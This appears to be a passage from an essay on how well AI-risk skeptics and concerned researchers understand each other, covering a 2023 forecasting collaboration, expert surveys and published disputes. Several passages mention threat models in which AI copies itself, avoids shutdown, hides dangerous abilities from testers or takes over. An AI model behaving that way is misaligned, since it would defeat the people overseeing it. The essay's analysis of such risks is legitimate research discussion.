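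The skeptics' heading claims that research will improve alignment and that people will keep AI under control. James argued that experts underrate "very good but not perfect guardrails", and Dean expected testing, security and restrictions to keep AI safe before it becomes superintelligent. In summarising the skeptics, the concerned participants mostly captured the claim about control. Ume wrote that dangers would be apparent before they became critical. Teshi wrote that people would have time to make progress on safety by trial and error, which is close to Dean's view. But neither mentioned James's claim that imperfect protection can be good enough. This omission is important because Riley's argument about a narrow target implies that nearly hitting it is not good enough.

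Some skeptics' wording also suggests that they had not fully understood the concerned view. Flint, giving the concerned side's best arguments, wrote that AIs would almost certainly attain "super-sentience" before 2100. Gus called extinction from AI a risk from "sentience", though he added that one might just call it independent agency. None of the concerned participants' quoted answers mentions sentience. Their arguments require a system that pursues goals effectively, whether or not it feels anything. A concerned judge might have noticed the word immediately in an anonymous essay.

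Blake would probably have done better. He wrote the concerned side's arguments the way a concerned person might, complaining about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their attachment to "irrelevancies like base rates".

### How strong the evidence of understanding is

Rosenberg and colleagues judged for themselves that the lists were similar. They had no rule for scoring a match and, unlike the judges in an ideological Turing test, they knew which group had written which list.

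The study also lacks a baseline for judging the concerned group's result of four headings out of six. Suppose the researchers had split the skeptics into two halves and compared their lists. If one half had produced only four of the other half's six headings, the concerned group would have done as well as the skeptics themselves. If each half had produced all six, the concerned group's result would look poor.

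Pooling the answers may make each group look better informed than its members are. Each person gave three arguments for each side, so nobody could show knowledge of all six headings. The 11 skeptics together could give up to 33 answers about the concerned group's arguments, and their pooled list would have looked complete even if only two people had thought of each argument. The researchers quote two skeptics for each of two headings on that list, instrumental convergence and careless incentives.

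Pooling also assumes that each group has a single position. The researchers asked participants how their forecasts would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Vincent, a concerned participant, would raise his probability of existential catastrophe to 60%, because he would see such growth as a sign of very powerful AI. Stella, also concerned, would lower hers to 1%, because she would take it to show that people had learned to control AI. A skeptic therefore could not state a single "concerned view" of rapid growth.

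The survey question was also ambiguous. Participants asked for the other side's best arguments could list the ones its members rely on or the ones they themselves found strongest. They may therefore have left out some arguments that they understood but thought weak, as a concerned researcher might have done with the argument about timing.

The researchers asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, not whether they felt understood by it. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. In their comments, some participants said the other group misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong.

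The conditions were also unusually good. The researchers had chosen people who explained themselves well and cooperated, paid them for their time, and stepped in when discussions became combative. Participants who could list the other side's arguments after eight weeks might not have been able to do so before. Because nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, the study mostly tested whether AI safety researchers and skeptical generalists could understand each other, and it is poor evidence about whether Soares could state LeCun's view.

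Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. The evidence is strong that the skeptics had been exposed to the arguments for AI risk, but at most moderate that the two groups understood each other. The researchers concede that some participants may still have misunderstood each other, and that there may be "a relevant level of understanding that is deeper than being able to summarize" arguments, perhaps one that takes longer to reach.

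### Why the forecasts barely moved

The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210, almost entirely for reasons that had little to do with the skeptics' arguments.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three mentioned how governments and the public responded to AI risk in the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three made the largest change in the study, from 60% to 30%. Another of the six had found humans' record of driving related species to extinction less bleak than expected, and one gave no reason.

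The sixth participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because of the discussions, but did not become more optimistic about alignment. They had come to think it more likely that AI would take over and some humans would survive, and gave this about a 10% chance. Under the study's definition, a collapse was an existential catastrophe only if it left either the world economy or the human population tiny for at least a million years. Some AI takeovers would not meet that definition, so the participant's forecast fell even though they thought losing control of AI was no less likely.

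Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The discussions clearly affected a few of them. One raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence after discussing it with someone, but later cut their overall forecast from 3% to 2% because they expected regulation to slow AI down. Another raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly after deciding that an AI might have no connection with humans. A third, choosing between tiny probabilities, admitted changing the number of zeros with "very little in the way of logic".

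The skeptics' median moved by only 0.02 percentage points over 80 hours, so the superforecasters in the tournament had probably lacked more than time with the case for AI risk. The skeptics may still have misunderstood the case at a deeper level, since their summaries left out the reasoning behind the concerned group's high numbers. But people can also understand an argument and reject it. Gus had followed the arguments for instrumental convergence, but said that he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to distrust thought experiments. Even in other sciences, where opponents often run experiments together, only about 34% of those surveyed said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

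### The two groups had different cruxes

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that would or would not happen by 2030. The researchers turned the best ones into questions. For each question, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the participant's forecast of catastrophe had to be if the event did not happen.

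To rank the questions they used the *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in question:

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

D measures how far the new probability q is from the old probability p:

D[q, p] = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the researchers' example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Finding out whether AI does this by 2030 would give her about 2% of the information she would get from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. A gain of that size was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

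The groups cared about different questions. The table shows the median forecast each group said it would make if an event happened by 2030. The starting medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.10% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a theoretical solution | 2% | 0.10% |
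| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.20% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament gives at least 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to kill everyone is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 25% | 0.75% |

The second row directly concerns alignment difficulty. Both groups gave a 5% chance that such a solution would be found by 2030. Finding one would nearly eliminate the concerned group's worry but leave the median skeptic's estimate at 0.10%. That estimate had room to fall, since it would have dropped to 0.05% if investment in AI collapsed. The skeptics may have given a low estimate because they expected dangerous AI to arrive slowly or thought killing everyone would be difficult, rather than because they thought alignment was easy.

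Distrust may also explain part of the result. Experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether a solution had been found, and the skeptics put little weight on such people's opinions. Gus said alignment researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he was not sure he should change his view just because they had changed theirs. The forecasts were also ten-minute forecasts by only 11 people in each group, and the researchers warn that chance could explain much of the ranking of the cruxes.

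Settling one crux did seem likely to bring the groups closer. The crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The researchers asked two versions of this question. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, one of the versions would narrow the disagreement more than any other question due to be settled by then. The researchers illustrate this with Yael and Blake.

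| Probability of existential catastrophe | At present | If testers find these abilities | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael thought a positive finding 31.5% likely, and Blake thought it 15% likely. The researchers combined these estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22%. The gap between the two would be 30.3 points after a positive finding and 19.2 points otherwise, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than at present. On the researchers' logarithmic scale for disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

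Resolving the best crux in the study would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement between Yael and Blake. The gap would narrow mainly if nothing alarming happened, because Yael would then become less worried. If testers did find the abilities, the two would end up further apart.

The wording also meant that people might argue about whether a positive finding counted. Blake observed that the question was about what testers could get a model to do under test conditions, and Eve thought that safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that the event had "technically occurred". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post thought that one of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the others for models built for specialised hardware.

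The researchers did not ask anyone to predict the other side's cruxes. They calculated the figures in two tables by combining one group's estimate of how likely an event was with the other group's own account of how it would respond. The tables may look like each group's prediction of how the other would update, but a skeptic could have contributed to them without knowing anything about how concerned people think.

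Such predictions would have been a harder test than the survey, as Ume's answer to the METR question shows. Ume, a member of the concerned group, put the chance of catastrophe at 60% but would have lowered it to 3% if testers found the abilities. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to have them would probably hide them, so a system that displayed them openly would most likely be aligned. A skeptic who knew every argument on the concerned group's list would still have expected the finding to alarm Ume.

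### Whether participants knew what would change their own minds

The study gives some reason to doubt people's forecasts of how they would react to events. The median concerned participant expected to forecast 20% if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies, and about 23% if it did not. Yet in those same two months, three concerned participants lowered their forecasts by 30, 5 and 3 percentage points, mainly because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this looks inconsistent, but it may not be, since a broad change in public opinion differs from the passage of particular policies. Still, the participant who went from 60% to 30% was certainly open to a large change.

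Answers also depended on how long people thought. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI within three years of each other, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant expected such disasters to raise the forecast to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, which was below the original forecast. Individual answers ranged from 6% to at least 90%.

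One skeptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. But a forecast should already be the average of the forecasts a person expects to make later, weighted by how likely each one is. His forecast was therefore too low, so he multiplied it by ten. To find out whether the other participants understood their own views any better, researchers would have to ask them again as the events in the questions happen or fail to happen.

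## Surveys that ask AI researchers what their colleagues believe

The 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration had eight weeks to learn what the other group thought, but most AI researchers get their impressions of other people's views from conferences, papers and social media. Survey organisers can test those impressions with little effort by asking each respondent whether they agree with a statement and what share of their colleagues they expect to agree. The organisers then compare the average guess with the actual share. Psychologists use the same method to study misperceptions in politics.

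### A worked example from 2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took the idea from a survey of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom rests on "what most people think most people think".

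One statement in the NLP survey was that scaling up existing techniques, with whatever resources this century might provide, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Scaling up means training the same kind of system with more data and computing power. 17% of respondents agreed or weakly agreed. Each respondent also guessed the share who would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so a guess of 40–60% became 50%. The average guess was 47%, which was 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey.

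The average guess of 47% could mean that NLP researchers wrongly believed there was a large pro-scaling camp, or that they had no idea how large it was, since respondents who picked one of the five ranges at random would have averaged 50%. Even if every respondent had known the true figure, the measured error wouldn't have been zero, because they would all have chosen 0–20%, which counts as 10%.

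The other statements help to separate misinformation from ignorance.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% | +22 |
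| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | −14 |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | −14 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | −2 |

In the first five rows, the average guess lies between the true figure and 50%. Michael and colleagues mention that this could happen if many respondents were unsure and chose something near the middle. That can't explain the row on explainable models, where the true figure was 50% and respondents guessed well below it. It also can't explain the guesses about two alternatives to pure scaling. About half of respondents thought that NLP would need explicit linguistic structure to solve some important problems, and about half thought it would need strong assumptions built in by experts. The average guesses were at least 12 points lower. Respondents therefore did overestimate how widely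 their field accepted scaling, though probably by less than 30 points.

Respondents who felt sure of their guesses were not more accurate. The 5% who called themselves completely confident had the largest average error of any group, 20.9 points. Those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5 points.

### Artificial general intelligence and catastrophe

Four statements in the same survey are closer to the dispute about alignment. On two of them, 58% of those who took a side said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% said that recent large models were a significant step towards it. Respondents expected their colleagues to be divided on both. Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knew AGI was controversial. That may be right, but these guesses are weak evidence for it, because respondents who had no idea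 what their colleagues thought would also have guessed close to half.

73% of respondents thought that automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents said they would have agreed with a milder version of the statement about catastrophe. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose how to train and use them. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could also agree with the statement, for example because they fear that an army will hand control of its weapons to a system that isn't ready.

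The figures come from 327 people, about 5% of the 6,323 who had published enough in the field's main venues to qualify. Anyone could take the survey, and 37% of respondents heard about it on Twitter. Americans and academics were overrepresented. This makes the guesses harder to score, because a respondent might have been right about the field but wrong about the unrepresentative 5% who answered. Michael and colleagues could check this for the statement about neighbouring sciences. Respondents in industry were less likely to agree with it than academics, but 68% of them still did, well above the average guess of 53%. Much of the error would therefore have remained with a different mix of academics and industry researchers.

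### What alignment researchers thought of each other

Two years later, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, put similar questions to people already concerned about AI. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 alignment researchers. A longer version, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, adds about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Respondents rated their agreement with statements beginning "I think", and then with the same statements beginning "I think the community believes".

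The alignment researchers knew which kinds of research their colleagues found promising. They correctly predicted more enthusiasm for testing models and studying their inner workings than for theoretical work. They were less accurate about the outlook for the field:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that their colleagues did.
- They were more hopeful than they expected each other to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.
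- They mostly rejected the idea that alignment research and making AI more capable are incompatible goals, but predicted that the community would accept it.

Respondents generally doubted that current research was on course to solve alignment before AGI, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But a skeptic who said in 2024 that alignment researchers expected AGI within five years and had little hope of progress would have been making the same mistake that alignment researchers made about one another. That mistake wouldn't show any special failure to understand opponents.

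AE Studio's wording makes some errors look larger than they are. If 60% of researchers accept a claim and 40% reject it, every respondent could reasonably agree that "the community believes" the claim. A chart would then show 60% agreement beside 100% predicted agreement, although nobody had made a mistake. This objection doesn't apply to the result on AGI, because respondents expected most of their colleagues to lean one way when most leaned the other.

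A harder problem is that the sample may be unrepresentative, since AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The effective altruists predicted that their community would rate AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 for promise as a cause, but their own ratings averaged 3.84. In the comments on the EA Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio defended its sample as almost entirely made up of highly engaged people. It also acknowledged that the predictions matched a commenter's 2020 findings better than the actual ratings did. The movement's views may have changed since 2020, or the respondents may have described the movement correctly but been unusual members of it themselves.

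### Experts who did not know the terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts were familiar with the ideas behind the concerned side's arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, and about ten people were AI safety researchers. Each respondent rated how well they knew various terms.

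| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it, but others had heard of it or knew a little. The terms were also a demanding test, since about four in ten respondents were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, two standard machine learning terms.

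Someone who has never met the term "instrumental convergence" probably can't state the concerned argument in its usual form, and would have trouble passing an ideological Turing test. But they may still know the idea. A researcher who trains game-playing agents, for example, might have noticed that they gather resources whatever the game rewards. In Field's survey, 63% barely knew the term, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of the sample accepted this conclusion while barely knowing the term. They may have done so for different reasons, such as expecting AI to resist shutdown because it imitates humans, without having thought about what most goals have in common.

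Someone who doesn't know an argument might still reject it after hearing it. Gus, a skeptic in the 2023 collaboration, knew the argument for instrumental convergence and was not persuaded. Field, however, suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, because respondents who knew safety terms tended to be more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

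This evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only about 23 respondents knew the term well or fairly well. Of these, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others, a difference of about three people in the smaller group. Including safety researchers also distorts the comparison, since they know the vocabulary from their work and may have chosen that work because they were worried about such risks.

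In a small experiment relevant to his explanation, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. One was by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who argues that alignment is a serious problem, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents' views hardly changed, whichever text they read. Unfamiliarity may still matter, because reading a few pages doesn't make someone familiar with a literature, and only 87 people continued past the reading. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that skeptics would become concerned if somebody explained the argument to them.

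Some written answers suggest what the skeptics thought they were rejecting. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent described AIs that develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Flint's "super-sentience" in the 2023 study was a similar misreading. Field found safety researchers somewhat less familiar with technical machine learning terms, but he had no matching test of whether they could explain why an engineer might think AI will remain a controllable tool.

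### Guesses that hardly depended on the group

Two more recent surveys asked AI experts to guess the probability other people assign to AI someday having subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. This question differs from alignment difficulty, but the guesses show how well experts judge what others think about an uncertain future.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The researchers' median probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034 was 25%, and the public's was 30%. When asked to guess these two medians, the typical researcher said 50% for both. The typical member of the public said 50% for the researchers and 40% for the public.

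Dreksler and colleagues asked other respondents for the year by which such a system would be 50% likely. Both groups' median answer was 2050. The typical researcher guessed 2050 for researchers and 2040 for the public, and the typical member of the public guessed 2050 for the public and 2035 for researchers. With this wording, each group judged itself correctly and thought the other expected such systems sooner. How well AI researchers seemed to know their own field therefore depended on the wording, since they appeared to misjudge it badly under the first.

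*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 people early in 2025 how likely it was that computers with subjective experience would exist by 2040. Each participant also predicted the median answer of their own expert group, and accurate predictions could raise their pay.

| Group | Number of people | Actual median | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
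| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |

Four of the five groups predicted between 30% and 33%, while their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Caviola and Saad call the philosophers and scientists remarkably accurate, but that group's median may just have been close to what nearly everybody guessed. The AI experts may have thought that they were unusually confident, or may not have allowed for the kind of person who volunteers for a survey about digital minds. Caviola and Saad also suggest that people who expect digital minds soon may be reluctant to say so, which would make that view seem rarer than it is.

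The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. One question, which looks like a test of what experts know about each other, described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would say, in December 2030, that each one best matched reality. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would choose the scenario with rapid progress. The institute first reported this figure as the scenario's probability, then changed the wording after critics objected. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that the scenario's probability can't be recovered from the answers, because the question didn't ask for it.

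The objection is sound. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 30% likely and expects everyone to recognise it if it happens. That panelist expects the share choosing the rapid scenario to be close to either 0% or 100%, and answers 30% as a hedge. Another panelist might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. They give the same answer but hold different beliefs about AI. Both are predicting what colleagues will choose in 2030, after seeing what happened, rather than reporting what colleagues believe now.

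The panel would be a good place to test whether experts and superforecasters know each other's views. In 2026 its members again forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. These forecasts measure how far apart the two groups are. The institute could also ask each group to predict the other's current median, as participants did in the 2022 tournament.

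### Guessing about a field and guessing about opponents

None of these surveys asked respondents to describe people who disagree with them. An NLP researcher who correctly guessed that 36% of the field thought an AI catastrophe plausible could still have been wrong about everything else those people believed.

The NLP survey contains the data for a better question. Among respondents who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% believed that recent models were a significant step towards it. Among those who did not, the figure was 37%. The researchers could have asked respondents who favoured work on AGI to guess that second figure. Someone who answered 5% would have assumed that nearly all opponents dismiss the progress, when more than a third accept it and must have another reason for giving AGI a low priority.

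Most respondents who thought an AI catastrophe was plausible also expected NLP research to do more good than harm in future. A colleague who guessed exactly how many people were in this group, but assumed they opposed the field, would have been wrong about most of them.

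## Published disputes in which the person described could reply

Published disputes can show whether researchers understand their opponents' reasons, which the surveys did not test. Critics write out what they think an opponent believes, and the opponent sometimes replies. A reader can then compare the critic's paraphrase with the opponent's original words and with the reply, in which the opponent may accept, amend or reject the paraphrase.

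These disputes are not a random sample, because people publish and remember exchanges that went unusually badly or well, and an opponent who finds a paraphrase accurate often doesn't mention it. The rejected paraphrases therefore show what kinds of mistakes AI researchers make when stating each other's views, but not how often they make them.

### A summary that both debaters checked

In late 2021 MIRI hosted a series of online conversations about alignment difficulty. In the first, Eliezer Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the debate for his newsletter. Shah was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky, so he was partly describing views he disagreed with. He emailed his draft to both men and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. The draft and the replies appear in a later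 transcript, "Shah and Yudkowsky".

| Shah's draft | Reply from the person described | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A four-step case is Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions | Amended |
| Yudkowsky expects catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of AI plans | This is "not my ontology"; catastrophe is what to expect by default | Amended |
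| Yudkowsky finds it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans | It is "just not plausible" | Rejected |
| Yudkowsky thinks an AI that only states plans might be a small improvement | It is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world | Rejected |
| Ngo places his hopes in "narrow AI" | He means any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency | Amended |
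| Ngo thinks narrow AI can't destroy the world, because humans won't carry out such plans | Plenty of humans would | Rejected |

The two men asked for changes to five of the twelve numbered points in Shah's draft and to the phrase "main argument". They left the other seven points alone, so they probably found them acceptable. Shah did fairly well for someone condensing a long, wandering conversation, but he knew the field and had followed the debate closely, so a less prepared critic would presumably do worse.

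One sentence in Shah's statement of Yudkowsky's view would have failed an ideological Turing test. Shah wrote that a plan can be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted its goal. Yudkowsky replied that the notion seemed confused and that he would never restate one of his own opinions that way.

The dispute over "plausible" shows why the person described isn't a perfect judge of the description's accuracy. Shah took the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". A miracle can be more plausible than others and still be very unlikely, so Yudkowsky hadn't contradicted himself, but Shah's mistake began with his wording. Yudkowsky was the authority on what he believed, but not on how a careful reader would interpret his words.

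Yudkowsky's objection to "main argument" raises a harder problem, which is that his emphasis changes with the person he is talking to. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, the transcript of the original debate, he explains that different people get stuck on different points, and asks readers to write "Eliezer replied that..." instead of "Eliezer's main reply is...". Shah complied, using "His argument in this dialogue" in the summary published in the Alignment Newsletter (2022).

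Before that, Shah had asked what role the argument played. It might be one of several independent reasons for pessimism, in which case refuting it would change almost nothing, or Yudkowsky's overall view might depend on it. Critics who follow Yudkowsky's rule will misquote him less often, but they still won't know which argument his view depends on unless he tells them.

### Mistakes made during the debate

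Ngo and Yudkowsky also described each other's views as they argued. Early in the debate, Yudkowsky set out his model of "the Other Person". He thought people who expect alignment to be fairly easy often have a particular method in mind and haven't noticed that one of its steps is extremely hard. Ngo replied that he wasn't confident in any particular method. He was uncertain how hard the problem would be, and thought evidence from the previous decade suggested it would be easier.

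Yudkowsky offered his model as a guess about many people, and it may fit some of them. But if he had applied it to Ngo, he would have looked for the flawed step in a plan Ngo didn't have.

A smaller mistake followed within the hour. Ngo wrote that humans want to take over the world "mainly because" doing so resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over their tribe. About eight minutes later, Yudkowsky listed points he disagreed with, including the claim that humans want to take over the world "only because" of this resemblance. Ngo answered that he didn't believe that either.

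Changing "mainly" to "only" made Ngo's claim much easier to refute. Ngo was arguing that an AI with a different history would be less likely to seek power. A single other reason for humans to seek power would disprove the claim that they do so only because of evolution. With "mainly", Ngo can accept that there are other reasons and still be right that the danger is smaller.

Yudkowsky also misjudged Ngo's motives, in a later discussion reproduced in Shah and Yudkowsky. Ngo had asked what impressive predictions had come from Yudkowsky's theory of *consequentialism*, which here means choosing plans by their expected results. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo had been "raised to believe" that powerful theories must make bold predictions, as Newton's theory of gravity did about Neptune. Ngo disagreed, saying he wanted predictions because he couldn't see the theory in Yudkowsky's head, and a successful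 prediction would be evidence that it was a well-defined idea rather than an evocative metaphor. He asked Yudkowsky to assume that he was at least making "a more interesting error than that".

Here Yudkowsky understood what Ngo was asking for but not why. If he had answered only the reason he imagined, by explaining why some good theories don't make bold predictions, Ngo would still have been unable to tell whether this theory was well defined.

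### Christiano's list

The more hopeful side made mistakes too. In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that AI might go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognisably within months. In his first disagreement, he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that a failure would be fatal, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before then.

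Two of Christiano's paraphrases drew corrections in the comments. In one, he wrote that Yudkowsky is fairly confident that nobody can train powerful systems by imitating human thoughts, because too much human thinking happens under the surface. A commenter had taken Yudkowsky to mean that such training wouldn't make a system safe, and a reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's own agrees. It grants that imitation can produce powerful systems, but predicts that it will eventually produce one that pursues its own goals and imitates people as a means to them. Christiano had turned a claim about safety into one about capability, then answered it with evidence that imitation was becoming economically competitive. Yudkowsky could accept that evidence without becoming more hopeful.

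The other correction is less certain. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea of training AI on small, safe tasks and combining the resulting abilities to build nanotechnology. A commenter tentatively read Yudkowsky as saying that such a system would either be too weak for the job or have acquired general intelligence and kill people once it was put to work. Christiano also warned that he might be misunderstanding what Yudkowsky had written about AI systems cooperating with one another. Both men knew the field well and had argued before, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain these mistakes.

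Each man also claimed to know what the other's view predicted. In a November 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, an AI system that learns to play Atari video games. He said he thought the reported result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI. Christiano wrote in 2022 that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions for ten years, he would have lost many of them to people more like Christiano.

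Claims that a result counts against someone's view depend on a paraphrase that nobody has checked. The critic has to know what that person would have predicted, and the only sure way to find out is to ask before the result is known. Christiano offered to make predictions on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would be good evidence.

### Two teams that described each other

Two forecasts published in April 2025 led to a more organised dispute. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people could keep it under control without solving alignment.

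AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* at length. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which attributes the criticism to Scott Alexander, a member of the *AI 2027* team. They accepted that he had made a good-faith effort but felt that he "mostly talks past us".

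Narayanan and Kapoor's best example concerns forecasting. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander's side replied that there was no reason to put the limit at the human level, because humans evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for perfect forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had explicitly rejected the idea that biology sets the limits of human ability. They think people's abilities come largely from their tools, including AI, so people will get better at forecasting as AI improves.

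AI Futures Project does mention teams and tools in its criticism, and credits Narayanan and Kapoor with identifying teams and tools as the best forecasters of the day. But it uses the history of better tools to argue that today's human level is not an upper limit, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard that history as central to their case. The critics had read the passage and knew the facts in it, but misunderstood what Narayanan and Kapoor were using those facts to support.

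AI Futures Project made a plainer mistake about how capable Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become. It describes the normal-technology scenario as one in which AI remains "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but later in the same essay it quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's description of a world where AI is "far more advanced than it is today".

*AI as Normal Technology* also argues in places against views that its best-known opponents don't hold. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI research to be automated gradually, without "a singular, discontinuous moment" when AI begins to improve itself. The *AI 2027* team replied that its model has no such moment either, because a curve can be continuous and still rise extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't named the team in that passage, and somebody else may expect a sudden jump.

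A second complaint is less convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that trying to stop powerful AI from spreading might concentrate the market in a few companies, and that encouraging open-source AI, which anybody can download and modify, might let a superintelligence escape control. AI Futures Project calls this a straw man because it doesn't want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone. But the passage it quotes doesn't attribute that position to anyone. People who complain of misrepresentation can misread their critics too, so their complaints need checking against the original text.

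### What writing together changed

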